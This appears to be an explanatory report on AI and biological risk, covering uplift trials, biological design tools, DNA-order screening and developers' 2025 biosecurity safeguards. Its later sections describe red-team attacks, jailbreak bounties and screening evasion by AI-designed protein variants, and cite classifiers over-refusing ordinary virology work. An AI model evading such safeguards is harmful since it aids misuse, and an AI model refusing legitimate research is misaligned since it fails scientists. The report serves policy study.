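| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams | Summer 2023 | Written plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 100 | GPT-4 | Written answers | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic | Small groups | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Acquisition proxy tasks | Ratio of 2.53 |
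| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 | 2025 or earlier | Laboratory work | No significant difference |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Mid-2025 | Laboratory work | Ratio of 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Mid-2025 | Computer-based problems | Ratio of 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | About 140 in biology | Pre-release model (published July 2026) | Written plans | No material uplift |

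The results of these trials vary mainly with the kind of task. Novices with AI answer difficult biology questions much better than novices without it. No trial has yet shown that AI helps novices complete a long laboratory project, but the results of the largest one do not rule out that it more than doubles their chances. In trials of planning, Anthropic and Amazon reached different results with different models, participants and scoring rules. Bengio and colleagues called the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed", which still fits the planning trials but is too vague for the evidence as a whole.

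Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the earlier studies and judged them immature in method and often speculative. They concluded that the available evidence did not show an immediate risk. Several of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop AI models, but their criticism was sound. Samples were tiny, and companies disclosed little about how they had tested their own models. The 2026 trials partly address these problems. Two of the biology trials had more than a hundred participants each, and Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance.

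Peppin and colleagues also asked for a credible account of how help with a task would lead to harm, and the newer trials do not provide one. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* had to use their own judgement to connect the two. They predicted that if a future repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high, so they evidently did not expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift. Thin evidence is also a poor basis for reassurance, and every model in the published laboratory trials is now more than a year old.

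### Novices or people with training

Almost all these trials recruited novices, but people with some training may be the greater concern. Bengio and colleagues leave this question open and cite Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's work on it. *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) treats an attack as a chain of steps that an attacker must complete in order. Capable attackers are rarer than incapable ones, so which group poses the greater risk depends on how steeply the odds of success fall along the chain.

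Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has ten steps, and that a trained person has a 90% chance of passing each step and a novice has a 50% chance. The trained person would complete the project 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and the novice only 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). Even with 100 novices for every trained person, a success would be more likely to come from the trained person. If the project had only five steps, the trained person would succeed 59% of the time and a novice 3%. The 100 novices would then average about three successes, making them the larger threat.

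On this model, the effect of AI depends on which steps it helps with. If AI does whole steps, it favours novices, who are numerous. If it doesn't help with the hardest step, it changes little for them, because that step still stops nearly everyone. Small improvements at every step could also add up. A person who becomes 10% more likely to pass each of ten steps is 2.6 times as likely to finish. This assumes the steps are independent, but in practice someone who struggles with one step will probably struggle with the next.

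Some evidence suggests that trained people gain too. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts improved more than the students, although neither gain was significant. Anthropic later found that biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of its Claude Mythos Preview, experts with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task, against 0.37 for the internet-only group, though even the best plans were not fully workable. These ratios are lower than the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found for novices, but the tasks differ, and a group with a lower baseline score can reach a higher ratio.

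The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more from AI than complete novices, because trained people can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. This is plausible given how often wrong advice misled Active Site's participants. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on participants' ability to grow cells. But everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so it could not show how much AI would help a biology graduate. Testing that would require a laboratory trial with trained people, and nobody has published one.

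## Biological design tools and the screening of DNA orders

The trials in the previous section tested AI models that give advice in words. Biological AI tools are trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and produce predictions or designs. For example, a drug developer can use one kind of tool to design a new protein that should bind to a target protein. Other tools predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation.

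### How the tools differ from chatbots

The main worry about chatbots is that they could help more people do what experts can already do, while the worry about biological design tools is that they could help experts do something new, such as make a pathogen worse than any in nature. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes this distinction and argues that anyone who wanted to create a dangerous new organism would need a design tool.

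Chatbot safeguards mostly work by recognising harmful requests and answers in ordinary language. A biological design tool may output a string of letters that stands for a gene, whose meaning is much harder to judge. Zakaria (2026) argues in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for the research institute RAND Europe, that rules built around refusals and content filters therefore fit these tools poorly.

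Governments also have trouble identifying which tools to regulate. They can identify the most powerful chatbots by the computing power used to train them. But the largest training runs for biology models use about a hundredth of the computing power of those for leading chatbots, according to *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI. Progress in biology models seems to depend more on good data than on computing power. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that a threshold based on computing power may miss high-risk tools for this reason.

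A handful of companies make the leading chatbots, while universities make most of the published biology models. Zakaria counts tools from 76 countries. GovAI considers self-regulation less likely to succeed among so many developers.

### Agents and chat interfaces

Many biological tools are hard to use without some programming and biology skills. Developers have begun to add chat interfaces, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can now run some of the tools for a user. Bengio and colleagues worry that this lets less skilled people use the tools. They acknowledge that there is little research on how much easier the tools have become to use, and that the effect on overall risk is unclear.

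In a later RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could manage initial interactions with biological tools. They recommended separate tests of whether agents can produce designs with these tools, which is the more worrying ability. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, reports in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that coding agents had made the tools' software more accessible than specialised scientific agents had in mid-2025. Some of the experts it consulted had also noticed a pause in efforts to connect chatbots to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious.

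Someone using an agent still has to ask for the right thing, recognise a bad design, and make and test a good one in a laboratory. In Active Site's trial, many novices with AI chose unworkable materials before they began the hands-on part of one task. Agents may therefore help a trained biologist who cannot program more than they help a complete novice. The published laboratory trials have not covered such biologists.

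### AI-generated virus genomes

Bengio and colleagues' main example of what design tools can do is a study of bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues report the first complete phage genomes designed by generative AI. They used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The study appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Science* in August 2026.

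The team generated thousands of candidates and selected nearly 300, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). They built 285 of these, and 16 (5.6%) produced working phages. Some of the 16 killed bacteria better than ΦX174, the natural phage used as the template for the designs. A mixture of the new phages also worked against bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, so the method might eventually help doctors treat infections that resist antibiotics.

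Bengio and colleagues write that the model generated a significantly modified virus "from scratch". "Modified" is more accurate than "from scratch", because the new phages are more than 90% similar to known ones, as Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* They were not trivial copies, however, since King and colleagues confirmed that one used a DNA-packaging protein only distantly related to the template's.

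The result does not transfer directly to viruses that infect people. The developers had left viruses of plants and animals out of the training data, so the model had much less data on them. Human cells are also far more complex than bacteria, and a human virus has to contend with an immune system. Testing would also be harder. Of the 285 phage designs, 269 failed, and the team could identify the 16 that worked only by testing them. Researchers can test phages safely in a dish of bacteria, but no test that simple would show whether a design worked in people.

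As of September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. It adds that the barriers between design and physical production are shrinking. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND plan for reducing these risks, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). But Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that researchers do not know how quickly an early ability to design viruses would become a complete one.

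### Leaving pathogens out of the training data

Other developers have also withheld data. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. Unlike a filter on requests, this safeguard still applies when people run the model on their own computers. But Epoch AI points out that users who have the model's parameters can partly undo it by training the model further on the missing data.

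Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests of this safeguard and concludes that it is a useful first step but an incomplete defence. The tests also suggest that the immediate danger is small, because Evo 2's predictions about viruses were too weak and unreliable to misuse easily.

It is also unclear how much data a developer would have to exclude. Berke asks whether a model needs data on a particular virus to reproduce it or could work out how from data on other viruses. If it could, developers would have to exclude data on many viruses to get much protection, which would make the model less useful for medicine.

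Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and colleagues propose controlling access to the data instead of leaving each developer to decide. Most biological data would stay open, but only approved users could access the small part that could teach a model to make viruses more dangerous. Pappas compares the plan to laboratory safety levels.

### The Global Risk Index

The phage study involved one family of models. For the whole field, Bengio and colleagues cite the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (Webster et al., 2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They report that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source.

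The Index began with 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. Most came from a search of the scientific literature, and experts suggested others. The researchers identified 367 that might have leading capabilities, then chose 57 to represent a range of tasks and designs. They rated each on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in each of the two higher categories, "Red" and "Amber".

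| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red (action recommended) | 13 | 23% |
| Red and fully open source | 8 | 14% |
| Amber (consider action) | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The 61.5% is therefore 8 of the 13 high-risk tools, and only 14% of the 57 assessed tools were both high-risk and fully open. The researchers chose the 57 from among the most capable tools, so these shares do not apply to biological tools in general, and the share of high-risk tools among all 1,131 is probably much lower than 23%.

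The Index also counts availability towards the rating, so a tool that anyone can download is more likely to rate Red than an equally capable one behind a login. This is sensible for deciding which tools need attention first, but it means that some of the overlap between "high-risk" and "open" comes from how the Index defines risk. The 61.5% figure is therefore not enough to conclude that developers are especially careless with their most dangerous tools.

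The ratings are also judgements about what tools could do. Zakaria recommends urgent testing of the priority tools and presents the Index as a way to choose them. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that such catalogues can record that a tool exists and whether it is open, but cannot necessarily establish what it enables someone to do.

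The Index is not a fully independent source for the International AI Safety Report 2026. Richard Moulange, who co-wrote the Index, also contributed to the report on this subject, according to a podcast page from 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit.

Most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the researchers assessed them, so the ratings will soon be out of date. RAND is developing an observatory that will find and rate new tools as they appear. It will publish summaries and share more detailed assessments only with trusted governments. Developers will also get a calculator to estimate the risk of their own tools, though RAND stresses that its results will not certify a tool as safe.

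### How few tools have safeguards

Bengio and colleagues also report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any form of safeguard. They cite Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Epoch AI, 2025), which gives the figures as "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 models. By either count, about ten had safeguards.

Epoch AI's newer survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. It finds safeguards on 3.2% of them, but that figure includes leading chatbots, 95% of which have safeguards. Without the chatbots, it is 1.4%, or roughly 17 models. Developers had documented a risk assessment before release for only 2.5% of all the models surveyed.

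These percentages partly overstate the problem, because many biological tools have no obvious harmful use and nobody would expect their developers to add safeguards. The share of high-risk tools with safeguards would be more useful, but neither survey reports it. The percentages also partly understate the problem, because Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards worked, and the survey counts some that users could easily remove.

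The newer survey also suggests that open-weight models may be a minority of biological AI tools, contrary to the International AI Safety Report's statement that most of these tools are open-weight. The survey found that 58% of models came with the code to run them, but only 23% with their trained parameters, even though few developers actively restrict access. It may have missed some releases, because an AI model extracted most of the details from published papers.

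### Screening DNA orders

Even a working design can't be used until someone makes the DNA. Researchers commonly order DNA from companies that make it to specification, and many of these companies check both the customer and the requested sequence. These checks are called DNA synthesis screening. Because screening is independent of AI developers, it can catch a dangerous order even if the customer used an AI tool without safeguards or no AI at all.

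Screening software looks for sequences that resemble those of known hazards. AI design tools could weaken this check because they can propose proteins that keep a natural protein's shape but have a different sequence. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Microsoft, examined how serious the problem was. According to heise online's *Study*, the team used an openly available AI tool to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening systems.

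The screening software missed thousands of the variants. The team then worked with screening providers to improve it before publishing the results. In a second test, the updated software caught 97% of the variants the team considered most dangerous, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

The test took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked. Many probably would not, since AI designs often fail in the laboratory. The missed 3% therefore does not mean that 3% of real attempts would succeed. The 97% figure applies only to variants of proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which entirely new proteins would be a concern is a significant future challenge.

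The study indicates that AI tools had opened a gap in screening, and that the companies were able to narrow it quickly once researchers told them. Such fixes help only where companies use the updated software, and in 2025 screening was largely voluntary.

### New screening rules in 2026

The United States partly changed this on 5 November 2026 with a national policy on DNA synthesis screening. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen orders for sequences of concern. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the policy will be fully in force in about October 2027, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*.

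Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he doubted whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency in charge, would have enough money to do so much work so quickly.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will screen every customer, which may be easier than running two systems. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend the requirement and that the legislative text already exists. In a commentary published with the phage study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University had also called for screening to be required by law, Xinhua reports.

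American screening rules could also spread to foreign suppliers without a treaty, because a company that wants American customers would have to meet American standards. This depends on the rules covering enough customers to justify the company's effort, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, identifies gridlock in Congress as an obstacle. Hopkins also describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

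By 2030, Sentinel Bio, the non-profit that helped to fund Active Site's trial, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). The second goal is harder to meet than the 97% in the Microsoft study may suggest, because that study measured whether software flagged a sequence, while a realistic test also depends on what a company's staff do next.

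Sentinel Bio also wants screening to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers. Detection rates alone do not show whether it does, because a system could catch nearly every dangerous order by flagging a large share of harmless ones. Researchers would then face delays, and suppliers would have a reason to screen less carefully.

Safeguards on the tools themselves changed less in 2026, and the main developments were nonbinding proposals. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by NTI, proposes that developers assess a tool's level of risk, offer different levels of access and verify that users are legitimate. Axios reports that RAND's August plan calls for several layers of protection and treats open tools and data as a greater concern than the proprietary ones that drug companies already keep private.

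### Open tools in medicine and the case for limits

Medical researchers have good reasons to want these tools open. Besides new phages against resistant bacteria, the tools could help design safer ways to deliver gene therapy. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes a 2025 case in which a biological model generated a new hypothesis about cancer cells that pointed to a possible treatment.

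Openness also lets researchers build on one another's work. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey was adapted from an existing one, and 58 of them derive from ESM-2, a family of protein models. A university group with little money can adapt such a model far more cheaply than it could train its own. Security researchers benefit too. The Microsoft team used an open tool to find the weakness in screening.

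Restrictions can hinder legitimate researchers. Researchers interviewed for NTI's horizon scan said that the safeguards on general-purpose models often blocked beneficial work. Verifying users could also be unfair, because a developer can confirm the credentials of a professor at a famous university more easily than those of a student at an unknown one.

The strongest reason to restrict some tools anyway is that a developer can lift a restriction later but cannot recall a released tool. Google DeepMind, for example, limits access to its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers. The Index also suggests that narrow restrictions may be enough, since about half of even the leading tools it assessed needed no immediate action.

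These arguments are compatible if developers assess each tool before release and restrict only the few that could contribute to serious harm. Most research would be unaffected. However, this would not address high-risk tools that are already open, and restricting a tool in one country may achieve little if a similar one is freely available in another. For those tools, DNA screening and public-health measures matter more. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that screening is only one measure among many. She argued for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whether it was natural or caused by a deliberate attack.

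## The biological safeguards three developers adopted in 2025

Nearly all leading chatbots have safeguards, unlike most of the biological tools described in the previous section. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections against biological misuse, though none had established that its models were dangerous enough to need them.

### From threshold to safeguards

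Each company follows a written policy: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each defined a capability threshold in advance, tested its new model before release, and added safeguards because the tests could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Testers often study a version of the model without safeguards so that it does not refuse their requests.

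A test may not show whether a model is above or below the threshold. Suppose a company set its threshold at a doubling of novices' success rate, and a trial estimated that the model multiplied that rate by 1.5, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 2.8. The best estimate would be below the threshold, but the trial could not exclude a doubling. A company that followed the 2025 procedure would add safeguards in this case, while one that acted only on proof of danger would release the model as usual.

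"Could not rule out" is a much weaker statement than "found". It depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model, and a company with small or crude tests will be able to clear fewer of its models. News coverage sometimes blurred the difference. Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), was firmer than OpenAI's statement justified, since the company had written that it lacked definitive evidence.

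Adopting safeguards before knowing whether they are needed makes sense because omitting necessary ones could contribute to an attack, a far worse outcome than using extra computing power and blocking some harmless questions.

| Model | Released | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Not determined whether the model needs the stronger safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | No definitive evidence that it reaches the threshold |
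| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Early warning reached; more study needed on the threshold itself |
| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | Treated as "High capability" as a precaution |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic set its threshold at the point where a model could "significantly assist" people with "basic STEM backgrounds" in acquiring, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic STEM background. A model that reaches the threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 protections. Anthropic had released all its earlier models at Level 2.

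Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the evidence in general terms. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks, including tasks about acquiring a virus, and some outside testers reported that it performed unlike any model they had tested before. Anthropic's trial with novices gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model from the same release, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not come near the threshold.

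Anthropic also wanted the safeguards to be working before they became necessary, and it expected to learn from running them. After testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it chose to protect its next leading model at level 3 whether or not it had established the need. The company said in its public announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, that it might remove the safeguards if further tests put the model below the threshold. It had already ruled out the need for level 4.

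### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 Thinking

ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, was the first system that OpenAI treated as "High capability" in biology. A model has High capability if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results. The agent outscored earlier OpenAI models, but not the median scientist with a PhD, on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures. It did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio also gave it ten World-Class Biology questions that require searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

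Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could lead a person with some experience to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

OpenAI said it adopted the safeguards because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and several small improvements could together carry a model across it even if none looked important alone. This reasoning avoids the mistake of comparing each model only with the one before it. However, because no single test result triggered the decision, an outsider cannot easily check it.

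The decision on GPT-5 Thinking shows more clearly how much these choices depended on judgement. SecureBio found the model about as capable as o3, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. It scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 42.0% for o3, and 47.6% on World-Class Biology, against 44.1%. On OpenAI's own new test of 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures that were not available online, GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by one percentage point. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking as High capability in August, but had released o3 in April without that designation. By the August standard, o3 had probably needed more safeguards than it received.

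### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and adds an extra step, an "alert threshold" for each one. Under the version of its framework then in force, an alert meant that a model might reach the critical level before the company's next tests, which is a weaker finding than having reached it.

To reach the critical level for biology, a model must be able to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. The increase is measured against what someone could do without generative AI. Anthropic similarly compares its models with the tools available in 2023. Under either baseline, a company cannot excuse a dangerous model because its competitors' latest models are just as helpful.

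According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model outscored its predecessors on multiple-choice tests and often gave more detailed answers. But the decision relied mainly on the model's general capabilities and the judgement of 15 experts, eight from the company and seven from outside. The experts explored attack scenarios with the model and estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chances. They thought it helped substantially more than web search in some parts of the process.

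These were opinions about a hypothetical attacker, and the model card describes no trial with novices. Separate outside testers found inconsistencies and mistakes that only an expert would recognise, which would make the model less useful to a beginner. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, and that deciding whether it had also reached the critical level would take more study. The company added safeguards in the meantime.

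### What each layer does

The safeguards work in layers, so that one can catch what another misses. The innermost layer is the model's own training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with biological weapons and to avoid detailed, practical answers on dual-use topics. OpenAI tested this training alone with difficult prompts from red-teamers (people asked to look for weaknesses) who had PhDs relevant to biosafety. The model answered 87.9% of these prompts safely, which left about one in eight for the other layers.

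The next layer consists of classifiers, which check requests and answers in real time and can block an answer before the user receives it. To build one, Anthropic lists the uses it prohibits, the weapons-related uses it may permit, and the uses that are clearly harmless. A language model generates examples of each, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. At first, Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 covered only biological weapons.

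OpenAI uses two models for this job. A fast one picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checks whether the content is dangerous. The slower model therefore doesn't have to process most of the traffic.

Monitoring software reviews conversations after they have taken place, so it can be slower and more thorough than a live classifier, but it cannot stop an answer from reaching the user. All three companies expect a would-be attacker to need many exchanges over a long time, which gives reviewers a chance to notice. At Google DeepMind, software flags suspicious use and human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, examine it. The companies can then close the account, and OpenAI may notify the police in extreme cases.

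OpenAI tested its monitoring on two days of traffic from its red-teamers. The system flagged every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. However, red-teamers are probably easier to spot than careful attackers because they spend most of their time seeking forbidden content.

Some legitimate researchers need answers that these layers block. Anthropic exempts certain customers from some of its classifiers after checking that the organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed the company's rules. Each exemption creates a risk that someone will steal the customer's login, so Anthropic keeps monitoring exempt users and watches for leaked credentials. OpenAI planned a similar programme for biodefence and the life sciences. Vetted customers would receive detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the system would still block requests about weapons. Developers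 have since extended this approach to cyber models.

These safeguards don't help if a thief copies the model's weights, its trained parameters, and runs it privately. Open-weight models carry the same risk without a theft, because anyone can download their weights. Anthropic reports more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, this limit would give staff time to notice a theft. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than a day to copy.

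Anthropic designed these controls mainly to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers. Google DeepMind protected Deep Think's weights at the second of RAND's five security levels, as Google DeepMind's framework required for this threshold.

### How well the safeguards performed

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the most detailed measurements. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company ran its classifiers on several sets of prompts and counted a prompt as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the request or the answer.

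| Prompts | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Anthropic's own biology uplift trial | 100% |
| Harmful biology questions combined with known evasion methods | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks on an early version of the classifiers | 98.3% |

The last two rates are high, but they are for attacks that Anthropic already knew about. The 99.7% figure is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the roughly 10,000 examples were all variations on 25 questions.

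Anthropic did not aim to block everything in the first two sets, because they omit the most hazardous material. The virology result therefore also indicates how much the classifiers hinder legitimate users. If they block 72% of that test's questions, a virologist without an exemption will often get no help with ordinary work. OpenAI seems to have set different limits. GPT-5 Thinking refused few or none of SecureBio's benchmark questions, but it refused every prompt in tests of longer tasks.

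Anthropic also challenged the public to get past an earlier set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who obtained the first answer, only four obtained all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. This suggests that the classifiers are a serious but not absolute obstacle to anyone without skill and patience. Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers with Claude Opus 4 and tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to defeat.

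Anthropic estimated that a publicly known and effective way around its safeguards would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. The company believes that an attacker needs steady help for weeks or months, in which case a one-day gap matters little. The gap would be much more serious if one short session were enough, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can give less assurance in that case. Its argument therefore depends as much on how long attackers need help as on the blocking rates.

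Anthropic can repair its classifiers quickly by training them on variations of a newly discovered attack. In one test, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. However, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that the classifiers blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thinks that more harmless examples in the training data would correct this.

OpenAI measured recall, the share of relevant content that a filter catches, and precision, the share of flagged content that is relevant. The fast classifier caught 96% of conversations about biology, with a precision of 73.7%. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to reduce the amount of relevant content the filters missed.

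Precision would be far lower in ordinary traffic, where dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 84 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The filter would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Developers therefore need a very low rate of false alarms, and they have people review accounts before banning them.

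Outsiders tested OpenAI's safeguards too. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs sent in 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial weaknesses, but judged it more resistant than comparable models. The UK AI Security Institute, which had internal information that an ordinary attacker would lack, found seven attacks that worked across many questions. OpenAI reports that it fixed all seven, but the institute had not retested the updated system when the system card came out.

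OpenAI also asked non-specialists to answer questions about two biological agents, with and without the protected version of ChatGPT agent. On one quiz, they averaged 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it. On the other, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. The results make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a moderate one.

Google DeepMind published no blocking rates for Deep Think. The model card reports that Deep Think scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on following instructions safely, and that it sometimes refused harmless requests. That test covered all subjects, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the biological safeguards contributed to these results or how well they work.

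*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a new version of Anthropic's safeguard system that is harder to defeat than an earlier research version. The earlier version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, or about one request in 260. The new version greatly reduces both figures. Wrongful refusals probably fall mostly on people who work in biology and chemistry, so the burden on a few users can still be heavy even when the average refusal rate is low.

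### Companies as their own judges

In each case, the company that stood to profit from the release wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. Transformer, quoted by Semafor, described the public as "relying on the good graces of AI companies". The May 2025 forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted that these safety plans were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for such models.

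Anthropic's policy required safeguards for Claude Opus 4 that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others might interpret it more strictly. Eight days before the release, it had also narrowed the range of attackers it had to protect the model's weights against. According to Anthropic's change log, the earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

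Anthropic replies that nobody can set a meaningful numerical target because there are no real-world statistics on AI-assisted attacks. It also argues that requiring perfect protection would impose burdens out of proportion to the benefit. The company has sometimes reported its own lapses. In October 2024, for example, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability.

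OpenAI and Google DeepMind both cite their use of outside testers. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for using them and for acting without definitive evidence. Outside testers make it harder for a company to overlook a problem, but the company still chooses what the testers can see and makes the final decision.

The three decisions count in the companies' favour, since each company accepted some cost and inconvenience that its tests had not strictly shown to be necessary. But the burden was modest and did not stop any of the releases, so the decisions are weak evidence of what a company would do if caution required it to hold back a valuable model.

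Errors in a developer's assessment of its own safeguards also matter more now. The LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* observes that OpenAI had previously been able to argue that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. With ChatGPT agent, the company argued for the first time that a model was safe because of its safeguards.

### Uneven reporting

Outsiders can check a company's judgement only if it publishes enough about its tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover details such as how many questions a test has, how human experts scored on it, who graded the answers and which safeguards were active. A company that considers a detail too dangerous to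 publish can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement that the work was sound.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found that reporting varied even within a single document. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one o3 benchmark, but 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any benchmark was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

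Such gaps can change how a reader understands a result. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio ran its harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added human scores and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and might have equalled them on the rest.

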